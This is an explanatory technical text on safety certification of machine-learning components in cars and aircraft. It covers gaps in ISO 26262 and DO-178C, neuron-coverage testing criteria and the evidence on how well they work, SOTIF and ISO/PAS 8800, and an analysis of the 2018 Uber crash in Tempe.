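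Another proposal is to use less machine learning. Before choosing a network, developers would check whether they can specify the requirement completely, and program it conventionally if they can. In Salay and Czarnecki's view, they could replace detecting all pedestrians within ten metres, which can't be completely specified, with detecting all obstacles within ten metres. Radar or lidar (laser ranging) with ordinary signal processing can do this, and a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids pedestrians. However, such a car may brake hard for a plastic bag on a motorway with a lorry close behind, and automatic emergency braking has a safety goal to prevent this.

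### Test failures and Swedish manufacturers' questions

Part 6 of ISO 26262 requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that developers must take every failed test seriously at every ASIL. In a conventional program, they can find the faulty line and correct it. A network with an error rate of 0.5% on 10,000 test images has 50 failures, and the usual remedy is to retrain it. Salay and colleagues point out that a retrained network can have a very different internal structure even if it behaves similarly, so developers may be unable to reuse their earlier safety assessment. Retraining can also introduce errors on images that the old network processed correctly.

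The standard treats hardware more leniently. Chips fail at random, and engineers only have to keep the failure rate below a target. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports that Swedish automotive experts asked whether a network's misclassifications could also count as hardware failures. They raised the question during six workshops in a research project whose partners included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo.

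The analogy between a chip's failure rate and a network's error rate is weak. Two identical chips rarely fail at the same moment, whereas two copies of a network make the same mistake on the same image. A chip's failure rate also depends largely on the chip and its operating conditions, while a network's error rate depends on how often it encounters the kinds of scene it misreads. The same network could therefore meet a target error rate in one city and miss it in another.

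The workshops left other questions open. Participants did not know whether ISO 26262 would class a network as a single unit or as a larger component. The answer affects which techniques apply. They also asked what sufficient coverage would mean for a network, and which measure of accuracy belongs in its requirements. For a camera system that detects animals, for example, they asked whether pictures taken from a car could be used to train the system for a truck, whose camera sits much higher.

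In the summer of 2017, Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, 20 of them in the automotive sector. Twenty-nine said their organisations found machine learning particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The researchers recruited through their own network and LinkedIn, and no respondent claimed to be a machine-learning expert, so these figures reflect the early opinions of a small group.

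### The 2018 edition and the next one

Both assessments of Part 6 used the 2011 edition, which ISO has since withdrawn. The counts would differ a little under the 2018 edition, which lists nine principles for software architecture instead of seven, but the obstacles remain. The main changes listed in the 2018 foreword include requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles, guidance for semiconductors and references to cybersecurity, but nothing on machine learning.

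ISO confirmed the current edition of ISO 26262 in 2024 and now marks it for revision. The standard covers only hazards from malfunctions and excludes the system's "nominal performance", meaning how well it does its job when nothing has broken. If a network misses a pedestrian in fog although every weight is intact, it is debatable whether anything has malfunctioned. ISO covers hazards of this kind in its SOTIF standard and has published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

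According to UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the third edition will adapt Part 6 to machine learning, add guidelines for training data and extend Annex C to the configuration of machine learning. Annex C covers calibration data and requires a specification for each value, which engineers cannot write for learned weights. Extending the annex will therefore help only if the new text requires something other than a specification for each weight.

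Forecasts suggest that the timetable has already slipped. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) predicted publication in late 2027. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, predicts the second quarter of 2028 and still lists the validation of machine learning, including training data, among the gaps the committees need to close.

### Networks that drive end to end

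In 2017 Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only within individual components. They argued against end-to-end driving, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. A conventional design has separate components for tasks such as finding the lane and planning a path.

Their main argument is that end-to-end networks lack the stable hierarchy of components that ISO 26262 relies on. Each component in that hierarchy has its own function, so assessors can understand a complicated system one part at a time. Researchers may find something like a lane detector inside an end-to-end network, but training produced it, and further training may move it or break it up. Engineers cannot develop that part separately or give it its own requirement. Most of the standard's techniques then have nothing to apply to, including the 41 that concern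 architecture. The applicability study assumed programmers would still write that architecture.

For their second argument, they cite a result by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua that, in some cases, end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training for separate tasks. The result does not show that this holds for every driving task, and both researchers were at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems.

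Tesla has since switched to a single network for city streets in Full Self-Driving version 12, a design the 2017 study advised against. Tesla sells the system as driver assistance, so a human driver is still supposed to supervise it, and one company's product does not settle which design is safer. The study based its recommendation on compatibility with ISO 26262, not on crash records. Separate components also have drawbacks. If a detector passes on only "pedestrian, 12 metres", the planning software cannot account for the fact that the pedestrian was looking at a phone.

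Salay and colleagues mention the standard's principle of restricting component size because it ought to prevent one component from taking over the whole driving task. They add that assessors may be unable to judge how complex a learned component is. Assessors cannot judge this from a line count, since the code of the 13-line digit reader would stay short even with the additional kinds of layer needed to drive a car.

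### The chain from requirement to code in DO-178C

DO-178C relies on an unbroken chain from the aircraft's requirements to the code the computer executes. For example, a high-level requirement might be that the software must warn the crew if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Developers refine it into a low-level requirement, detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly, such as "set the warning when the height is under 500 feet and the landing-gear signal is not 'down'". A line or two of code then implements it.

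Developers record these links in both directions to show that every requirement has code and every piece of code has a requirement. Structural coverage is a further check for code that no requirement calls for. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) report *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) identifies this combination as the basis for claiming that the software does what its requirements state and nothing else. The project's members came from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organisations.

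For a network that finds other aircraft in camera images, developers can still write the high-level requirement, for example that it report every aircraft within three kilometres, with a stated error rate. But they cannot trace that requirement to the next level of detail. AVSI notes that engineers can extract a network's weights and connections, but that this information does not describe the intended behaviour.

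Declaring the trained weights to be the low-level requirements would only move the traceability gap to between the low-level and high-level requirements. The code would trace to the weights, and tests could confirm that it used each one correctly. But DO-178C also requires developers to verify that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, and nobody can do this by reading a list of weights.

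Tracing upwards, from weights to requirements, fails less visibly. The developer can link every weight to the single requirement to find aircraft, so the trace looks complete. But if the network has also learned to report an aircraft whenever a particular cloud appears, the same weights produce that behaviour, and the trace will not expose it. Structural coverage, which a single test can satisfy, will not expose it either.

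These gaps also affect the design of the whole aircraft. Safety engineers assign failure rates to hardware, but AVSI explains that they trust rigorous development to keep software errors from contributing to hazards. This trust lets them run the same program on several computers and count the copies as protection against hardware faults. If they trust a network less than ordinary software, extra copies do not restore that trust, because every copy has the same errors from training.

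Much of DO-178C still applies, however. Developers still have to plan their work, keep every version under control and have independent staff check that they followed the plans. AVSI would extend version control to the training data and the network's design. It would also bar networks from learning in service and require developers to recertify each retrained version before it flies. AVSI concludes that current guidance is "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning.

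A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE reached a similar view after reviewing the aviation standards for systems, software and hardware. SAE International published the result as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021). *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the committee found the existing standards were not designed for specifications that consist of data, or for the uncertainty that comes with them. The committee was also concerned that gaps in training data could cause unintended behaviour that would be hard to predict or detect with conventional methods. EASA and the FAA have endorsed these concerns.

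### Keeping the aims and replacing the techniques

Salay and colleagues take the opposing view that much of Part 6 has the right goals but lists the wrong techniques. For example, the rule about variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug, so they suggest that ISO require accepted techniques for increasing clarity without specifying which ones. This would also help programmers who use less common kinds of programming language, which the current list fits poorly.

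Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists ten design principles for achieving eight properties, including simplicity, robustness and testability. Salay and Czarnecki found that the principles fit trained models poorly but that all eight properties are still worth having. They also found no generally accepted principles for achieving those properties in a neural network. Restating the requirement in terms of the properties would remove irrelevant rules, but developers would still not know how to comply.

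The FAA has explored a more radical version for aviation, called the Overarching Properties. Instead of completing a list of activities, an applicant would have to show three things:

- The defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
- The implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour in foreseeable conditions.
- Anything in the implementation beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety.

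None of these statements depends on the component being code. AVSI considers them well suited to machine learning but warns that they don't make the argument easier. An applicant with a camera network would still have to define "aircraft" completely for the first property and find the unwanted response to clouds for the third. For cars, Borg and colleagues doubt that incremental updates to ISO 26262 are enough and call for new standards.

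The best evidence for keeping the existing framework is an actual approval. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The FAA and Collins used the agency's issue paper process, which settles novel certification questions case by case, to agree on how to show compliance. Collins described the network, its operating conditions and its training data, and supplied test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that developers can certify such algorithms under existing processes if they provide enough supporting data and analysis.

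The case avoided both main obstacles. The older algorithm can calculate an answer for any input, so the developers had the specification that a pedestrian detector lacks. The function was also rated DAL D, a level at which DO-178C sets no structural coverage objectives. The case shows that a regulator will accept new kinds of evidence for a low-risk function, but it does not show what evidence would be enough for a camera network whose failure could bring down an aircraft. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the committee drafting aviation's machine-learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, had limited the first edition to levels C and D because members could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

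## Can coverage be measured over neurons instead of lines of code?

Salay and Czarnecki concluded that developers of a learned component would have to measure structural coverage over the trained model. Pei and colleagues had already proposed one such measure, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore*, the 2017 study in which ten random inputs ran every line of each network's code. They treated a neuron, another name for one of a network's units, as the counterpart of a statement in a program. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers that followed this idea and lists dozens of competing criteria.

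### Counting neurons

A neuron counts as covered once at least one test pushes its output above a threshold t. For a set of tests,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Suppose a network has one layer of four hidden neurons, and three test images produce these outputs:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
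| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the tests cover neurons 1, 2 and 3, so coverage is 75%. It falls to 50% with a threshold of 0.5 and to 25% with 0.75. No requirement determines which threshold is right. Image 3 doesn't increase coverage at any of these thresholds, although it is the only image that turns on neurons 1, 2 and 3 together.

At a threshold of 0, neuron coverage requires each neuron to be on for at least one input, but doesn't require any neuron to be off. It is therefore even easier to satisfy than branch coverage of the written-out digit reader, for which a dozen or so images are usually enough. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) likewise notes that a few inputs from the training data can reach 100% neuron coverage.

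Lei Ma and colleagues proposed finer criteria in 2018 under the name DeepGauge. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. For k-multisection coverage, they divide that range into k equal sections and count the sections in which some test lands. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it. For top-k coverage, a neuron has to be among the k most active in its layer in at least one test. If every neuron's training outputs ranged from 0 to 1, the three images would score as follows:

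| Criterion | Covered |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 2 of 4 neurons |
| 5-multisection coverage | 9 of 20 sections |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0 of 4 neurons |
| Top-1 coverage | 2 of 4 neurons |

Multisection coverage is much harder to complete than neuron coverage, because a tester has to find inputs that bring every neuron to every level of activation. The boundary criteria give higher scores to tests that differ from the training data. A perfect score for strong activation would require tests to drive every neuron above its highest activation in training, which ordinary driving scenes may never do.

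### Adapting MC/DC

MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. Sun and colleagues adapted it to neural networks by treating a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Their sign-sign coverage is the share of neuron pairs (a, b) in adjacent layers that the tests cover. Two inputs cover a pair if a switches between on and off, all the other neurons in a's layer keep their state, and b switches too. Tests that cover every pair also switch on every hidden neuron, so the criterion is stricter than neuron coverage.

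Their own worked example exposes a weakness. The first hidden layer has three neurons, whose sums are 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for one input and −1, 2 and −1 for another. Sun and colleagues count a sum of exactly zero as on, so only neuron 1 switches. A neuron in the next layer computes

2 × (neuron 1) − 7 × (neuron 2) + (neuron 3)

from their outputs. Its sum drops from 0.8 to −14, so it switches off, and the pair counts as covered. But the −14 comes entirely from neuron 2, whose output rose from 0 to 2 while it stayed on. If only neuron 1 had changed, the sum would have been 0 and the later neuron would have stayed on.

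A tester can remove the influence of a condition in a program by holding it fixed at true or false, but a neuron whose on/off state is fixed can still have an influence because its output value can change. Sun and colleagues added three companion criteria that cover changes in value, but the tester has to decide how large a change must be to count.

Sun and colleagues tried sign-sign coverage on ten digit-reading networks, each at least 97% accurate, and used an optimisation program to generate inputs for uncovered pairs. Coverage reached between 87% and 100%. Between 6% and 19% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that a person would give the same answer although the network gives a different one. Sun and colleagues took this as evidence that the criterion helps to find faults. However, their optimisation program also kept each new image as close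 as possible to an existing one, much as an attacker would to find adversarial examples. The experiment therefore cannot separate the contribution of the criterion from that of the search.

### Measuring novelty and spread

In 2019 Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo argued that good tests should range from inputs that resemble the training data to inputs that differ greatly from it. Their measure, surprise adequacy, compares the neuron outputs for a test with those recorded for the training data. A simple version is the distance to the nearest training example. In the four-neuron example, image 1 would be 0.1 away from a training image with outputs 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0. Published versions use more elaborate distances or estimate how likely the outputs are.

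To turn surprise into coverage, the tester chooses an upper limit, divides the range from zero to that limit into equal buckets and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and ten buckets, tests with surprise values of 0.1, 0.15 and 1.3 cover two buckets, or 20%.

Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang objected in 2023 that most existing criteria cut continuous outputs into arbitrary pieces and treat neurons as if they were independent. Their alternative, neural coverage (NLC), has no thresholds or buckets. For a layer of m neurons,

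NLC of the layer = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

Here cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j, which measures how much their outputs vary together across the tests. When i and j are the same neuron, it is the variance, or spread, of that neuron's outputs. The score for the network is the sum over its layers, and a higher score should mean a more varied set of tests.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

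Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The score ends at 62.5 if the 5 and −5 come first, but at 100 if the 10 and −10 come first. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images for several networks 20 times. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied.

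They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so NLC reveals little about the rest of the network. Because NLC has no maximum, testers can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Two of these critics, Kim and Yoo, helped devise surprise adequacy, a competing measure, but anyone can check their calculations.

Criteria with thresholds or sections avoid these problems, since a covered section stays covered and the number of sections is finite. But the tester has to choose the sections. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a continuous measure could avoid both difficulties.

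### Does higher coverage find more errors?

Guo and colleagues counted 19 empirical studies of these methods up to May 2025. In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the rate of misclassification on natural inputs. Earlier experiments had seemed more promising because their high-coverage tests came from methods that deliberately searched for adversarial examples. Li and colleagues attributed the errors mainly to that search rather than to the coverage criteria, and the sign-sign experiment has the same ambiguity.

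Larger test sets tend to have both higher coverage and more errors, so in 2024 Ming Yan and colleagues compared sets of equal size with different proportions of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose as the proportion increased, but the criteria based directly on neuron outputs did not. Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result that year for errors on natural inputs. Surprise coverage therefore has better support than neuron coverage as a sign of errors. An earlier study by Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella found that both were less sensitive measures of a test set than deliberately damaging the network and checking whether the tests detect the damage.

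Neuron coverage is also a poor indicator of a network's quality. Dong and colleagues found that it correlates only weakly with robustness, which is how well a network keeps its answers when inputs change slightly. In other studies, retraining a network on inputs that raised coverage did not reliably make it more robust, and direct adversarial attacks found errors more effectively.

Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in 2020 whether neuron coverage was even a meaningful target. They examined the errors that generated tests found, how natural the inputs looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread across the classes. They measured that spread as

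output impartiality = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log C

where p(c) is the share of tests that the network assigns to class c, and C is the number of classes. Tests that produce all ten digits equally often score 1, while tests that always produce an 8 score 0. The study found that pursuing higher neuron coverage could make the inputs less natural and sometimes went with finding fewer faults. A team that set 100% neuron coverage as a goal could therefore end up with worse tests.

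Most of this evidence comes from small images. The MNIST digits appear in 64 of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues surveyed. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It tested seven criteria, including NLC, on models with between 110 million and 7 billion weights.

For each classification task, they took 5,000 texts that the model had classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a change that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The other had a change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage responds to errors, adding the wrongly classified copies should raise it more than adding the correctly classified ones.

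It did, but only slightly. The average difference was about 0.3 percentage points (Ren and colleagues give both 0.28 and 0.32). Boundary coverage shows why this matters:

| Type of model | Increase from harmless changes | Increase from changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Encoder-only | 19.3 points | 19.8 points |
| Encoder-decoder | 20.8 points | 19.9 points |

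Nearly all of the increase occurred because the inputs were new. Repeated runs suggest that the small remainder is real for several criteria, but a tester could not tell from a 20-point rise in coverage whether the new tests had exposed any errors.

### A branch has a requirement, but a neuron may not

A weak correlation with errors would not be enough to reject neuron coverage, since Inozemtseva and Holmes found the same weak correlation for ordinary code coverage. Kim and colleagues add that coverage and the ability to find faults are different properties. A single test that exposes a fault can cover less than a large suite that exposes none.

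Code coverage also helps testers find out why code was not exercised, but this use does not carry over to neurons. In a conventional program, a branch usually corresponds to a distinct case in the requirements, so a tester can read an uncovered branch's condition and trace the gap to a missing test, a missing requirement or unwanted code.

Suppose neuron 4 in the four-neuron example stays off in every test. Nobody wrote a requirement for it, and the tester cannot tell from its incoming weights which driving situation is missing. It might respond to cyclists, to a pattern that never occurs on roads or to nothing at all. An optimisation program may find an image that switches it on, but that image could be meaningless noise. In that case, the tester would have raised the coverage percentage without learning whether the tests had omitted anything important.

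Even when a neuron responds to something recognisable, testers learn little about the network's behaviour from covering it once, because the neuron's effect on the output depends on how strongly it activates and on what the other neurons are doing. A program statement, by contrast, carries out the same instruction each time it runs.

The score can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Suppose a developer multiplies neuron 3's incoming weights and bias by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten. A ReLU neuron's output then becomes ten times larger, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase, so the network gives the same answer for every image. But neuron 3's output for image 1 rises from 0.3 to 3. With a threshold of 0.5, the same tests now give 75% coverage instead of 50%.

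Rescaling also changes NLC, because it multiplies the neuron's variance by 100. It doesn't change multisection coverage, because the range recorded in training grows in proportion to the neuron's output. But multisection coverage still depends on which neurons training produced, and retraining can produce different ones, so a list of uncovered neurons is a poor basis for lasting test requirements.

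### Coverage as a guide to testing

A more modest claim for these criteria is that they can help testers choose varied inputs. Ren and colleagues tested this by comparing sets of texts whose diversity they had controlled. They applied 11 settings of the seven criteria to each of three models, for a total of 33 configurations.

A test of category diversity compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split equally between two classes. Coverage increased at each step in 30 of the 33 configurations. The first increase is unsurprising because adding tests cannot lower most of these measures. The second is more informative because both sets contained 5,000 texts.

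To test whether coverage reflects diversity within the whole set, they compared the original 5,000 texts with sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them many times. The original texts should score highest, followed by a large set of altered texts and then a smaller one. Coverage matched this order in 26 of the 33 configurations, and in 18 of 22 further configurations for text-generation tasks. NLC and its variant accounted for many of the failures.

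This second comparison depends on the expected order being right. Ren and colleagues took that order from the study that introduced NLC, but Kim and colleagues dispute it. In an experiment with photographs, they showed that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images could produce a pattern of neuron outputs close to that of the full test set. Whether those copies count as diverse depends on whether a tester cares about variety in the pictures or in the network's response to them. The result for categories is less open to this objection, although a tester with labelled data could simply count the categories.

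Coverage may be more useful when the data has no labels. People have to label test images by hand, so developers want to choose the most informative ones from a large collection. They can also choose by the network's uncertainty, which is high when several answers receive similar scores. Studies in 2021 and 2022 found that uncertainty worked better than coverage. Wang and colleagues later found that one form of surprise coverage was better than uncertainty at ranking natural errors near the top, so it is not settled which method is better.

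Coverage can also guide the generation of new tests, a process called coverage-guided fuzzing. A program picks an existing input, alters it at random and runs the network on the result. If the answer is wrong, the program saves the altered input as a failure. If the answer is right and the altered input increases coverage, the program keeps it as a starting point for further changes. It discards all other altered inputs.

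Ren and colleagues began with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered ones with each method:

| Guidance | Altered texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The combination found 456 more errors than random changes did, an increase of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which does not match these counts.) Neuron coverage alone added only 15 errors. Each method got the same number of texts but not the same computing time, and calculating all three measures took about 265 seconds. A tester could have used that time for more random changes, so the practical advantage may be smaller than 29%.

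Generated tests also need a correct answer to compare the network's output with. Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella found in 2023 that test generators often changed an input so much that its original label no longer applied. If a generator alters an image of a 3 until people read it as an 8, then 8 is the correct answer, but the generator records an error because the label is still 3. People may therefore have to check the failures before developers can use them as evidence.

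Even with valid inputs, coverage over neurons can miss a failure in which the network does not distinguish a hazard from a safe scene. Suppose a camera network responds to a pedestrian in dark clothing at night exactly as it responds to an empty road. If the test set already includes the empty road, adding the pedestrian image covers no new neuron, section or bucket. NLC may shift, but only as it would if the tester had entered the empty road twice. A tester who keeps only images that cover something new would discard the one that exposes the failure. This tester needs a list of conditions that does not come from the network, such as the lighting, weather and road users in the system's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is designed to work).

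## What do the automotive standards SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for instead?

Testers can check whether a camera network copes with a pedestrian in dark clothing only if they think of that situation first. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), sets out a procedure for finding such situations. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour related to functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming of specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. A triggering condition is an external circumstance that turns the shortcoming into hazardous behaviour, as low sun might for a camera.

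ISO 26262 does not cover hazards from functional insufficiencies because it assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 does cover, but says it needs different measures. It includes the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in the scope of ISO 21448.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car with an operator supervising from behind the wheel killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, records that the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The system's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact,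 when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), and the system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Stationary or along the next lane |
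| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could extrapolate their path if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

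These errors used up the time available for stopping. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Within those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, so this one had to start braking just over two seconds before the impact to stop in time. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The car was still going about 39 mph when it hit her.

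The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor, and also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's "functional limitations".

In SOTIF terms, the specification was insufficient because it did not account for jaywalkers and discarded an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Performance was insufficient because the classifier did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Darkness is a less certain part of that condition, since nearly all the classifications came from the lidar, which supplies its own light.

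Better code metrics would not have revealed this. Suppose the programmers wrote the reset as "if the class has changed, clear the positions". A test in which the classification changes from vehicle to bicycle runs that line and passes, because the design calls for the reset. A second test in which the class stays the same completes branch coverage and MC/DC. Deleting the harmful rule would lower the cyclomatic complexity by one, as would deleting a useful safety check.

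Structural coverage can expose code that no requirement calls for, but in Tempe both the requirement and the code that would have met it were missing. A reviewer could have found the reset rule by asking what happens to someone who crosses between junctions, but only after thinking of that situation. This is true whether programmers wrote the classifier or trained it.

### From known to unknown scenarios

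ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

"Known" refers to what the developers know. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, but if a team has not considered this, the scenario belongs in area 3. Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable.

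Developers begin by describing the function, its operational design domain and the known limits of its sensors and algorithms. For example, Uber allowed its test cars in Tempe to drive themselves at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, by day or night, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The developers then identify hazards much as they would under ISO 26262, but they set limits on residual risk, called acceptance criteria, instead of assigning an ASIL.

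A validation target turns such a criterion into something testers can measure. Suppose a manufacturer tolerates one serious injury from unwanted braking in 100 million hours of driving. Suppose also that another vehicle is close behind in one in ten unwanted braking events, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one in ten of those cases, and one in ten collisions causes a serious injury. Then one unwanted braking event in 1,000 causes a serious injury, so the system may brake without cause at most once in 100,000 hours. The validation target is the amount of driving or simulation needed to demonstrate that rate, and for rare failures it can be impractically large.

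Developers next search for triggering conditions, considering planning algorithms, sensors, actuators and foreseeable misuse. They can start from a weakness, such as a classifier that confuses pedestrians with cyclists, and look for situations that would expose it. They can also start from a situation, such as a person pushing a bicycle, and work out how the system would respond. ISO gives driver inattention while using an assistance system as an example of the human factors developers must consider. An operator looking at a phone, as in Tempe, would be an obvious case to analyse.

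If a system's response to a triggering condition is unacceptable, developers can modify the system, restrict its use, hand control to a person or take measures against misuse. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second pause. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it restricted the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The company told the NTSB that removing the pause had not increased false alarms at that speed, which left open whether it would at 45 mph.

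Developers then verify the system in known scenarios, testing sensing, planning and actuation separately before testing the integrated system. Uber did something similar when it replayed the sensor data from Tempe through its revised software. The company reported that the software would have classified the woman correctly 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the changes fixed that scenario, but little evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual road user.

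For unknown scenarios, developers rely on long road tests and on simulations that vary conditions without anyone planning each case. They count instances of hazardous behaviour, compare the total with the validation target, and investigate each new cause. This stage has no equivalent of 100% coverage, because nobody can list every situation on a road the way a tool can list every branch in a program. A claim to have tested 95% of scenarios therefore depends on who compiled the list of scenarios.

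Finally, the developers judge whether the residual risk is low enough for release, and after release they monitor the vehicles in use. The 2022 standard added a clause on this operation phase to ISO's 2019 specification for SOTIF. When monitoring reveals a new hazard, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and the developers repeat the earlier steps for it.

ISO 21448 works mainly at the level of the function and the vehicle. If developers discover that a network misses pedestrians in low sun, its procedure has them record this and either fix it or restrict the function. It gives them little help in deciding how many low-sun images to collect, checking the labels, or showing that retraining has not caused new errors elsewhere. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, locates the standard's treatment of machine learning in Annex D.2. Annex D contains guidance but no requirements.

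### Dividing the system under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 to address what happens inside the learned component. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also covers components outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. It leaves hazard analysis to engineers working on the whole vehicle.

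*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains which standard applies to each part of a vehicle function that uses AI. An AI system consists of one or more components, and an AI model is the component that draws inferences from its input, such as a trained network with its weights. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the model and the AI system as a whole. ISO 26262 still applies to the other components, including those inside the AI system, and to the rest of the vehicle function.

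In a speed-limit sign reader, for example, ISO 26262 would cover the program that crops and brightens each camera image before it reaches the network. It would also cover the software that decides how the car reacts to the sign. The trained network would come under ISO/PAS 8800. That specification requires developers to meet ISO 26262 for ordinary faults in the network's inference code and hardware, so code-level evidence is still relevant to those faults.

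Annex C analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, as Salay and Czarnecki had done earlier for Part 6. Annex F covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks, which participants in the Swedish workshops could not settle.

### Requirements for a stop-sign detector

Developers can specify how well the network must perform, even though they cannot specify what every weight should be. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points for these AI safety requirements, including the safety requirements that vehicle engineers assign to the AI system, the definition of its possible inputs, safety analyses and any insufficiencies that appear in use.

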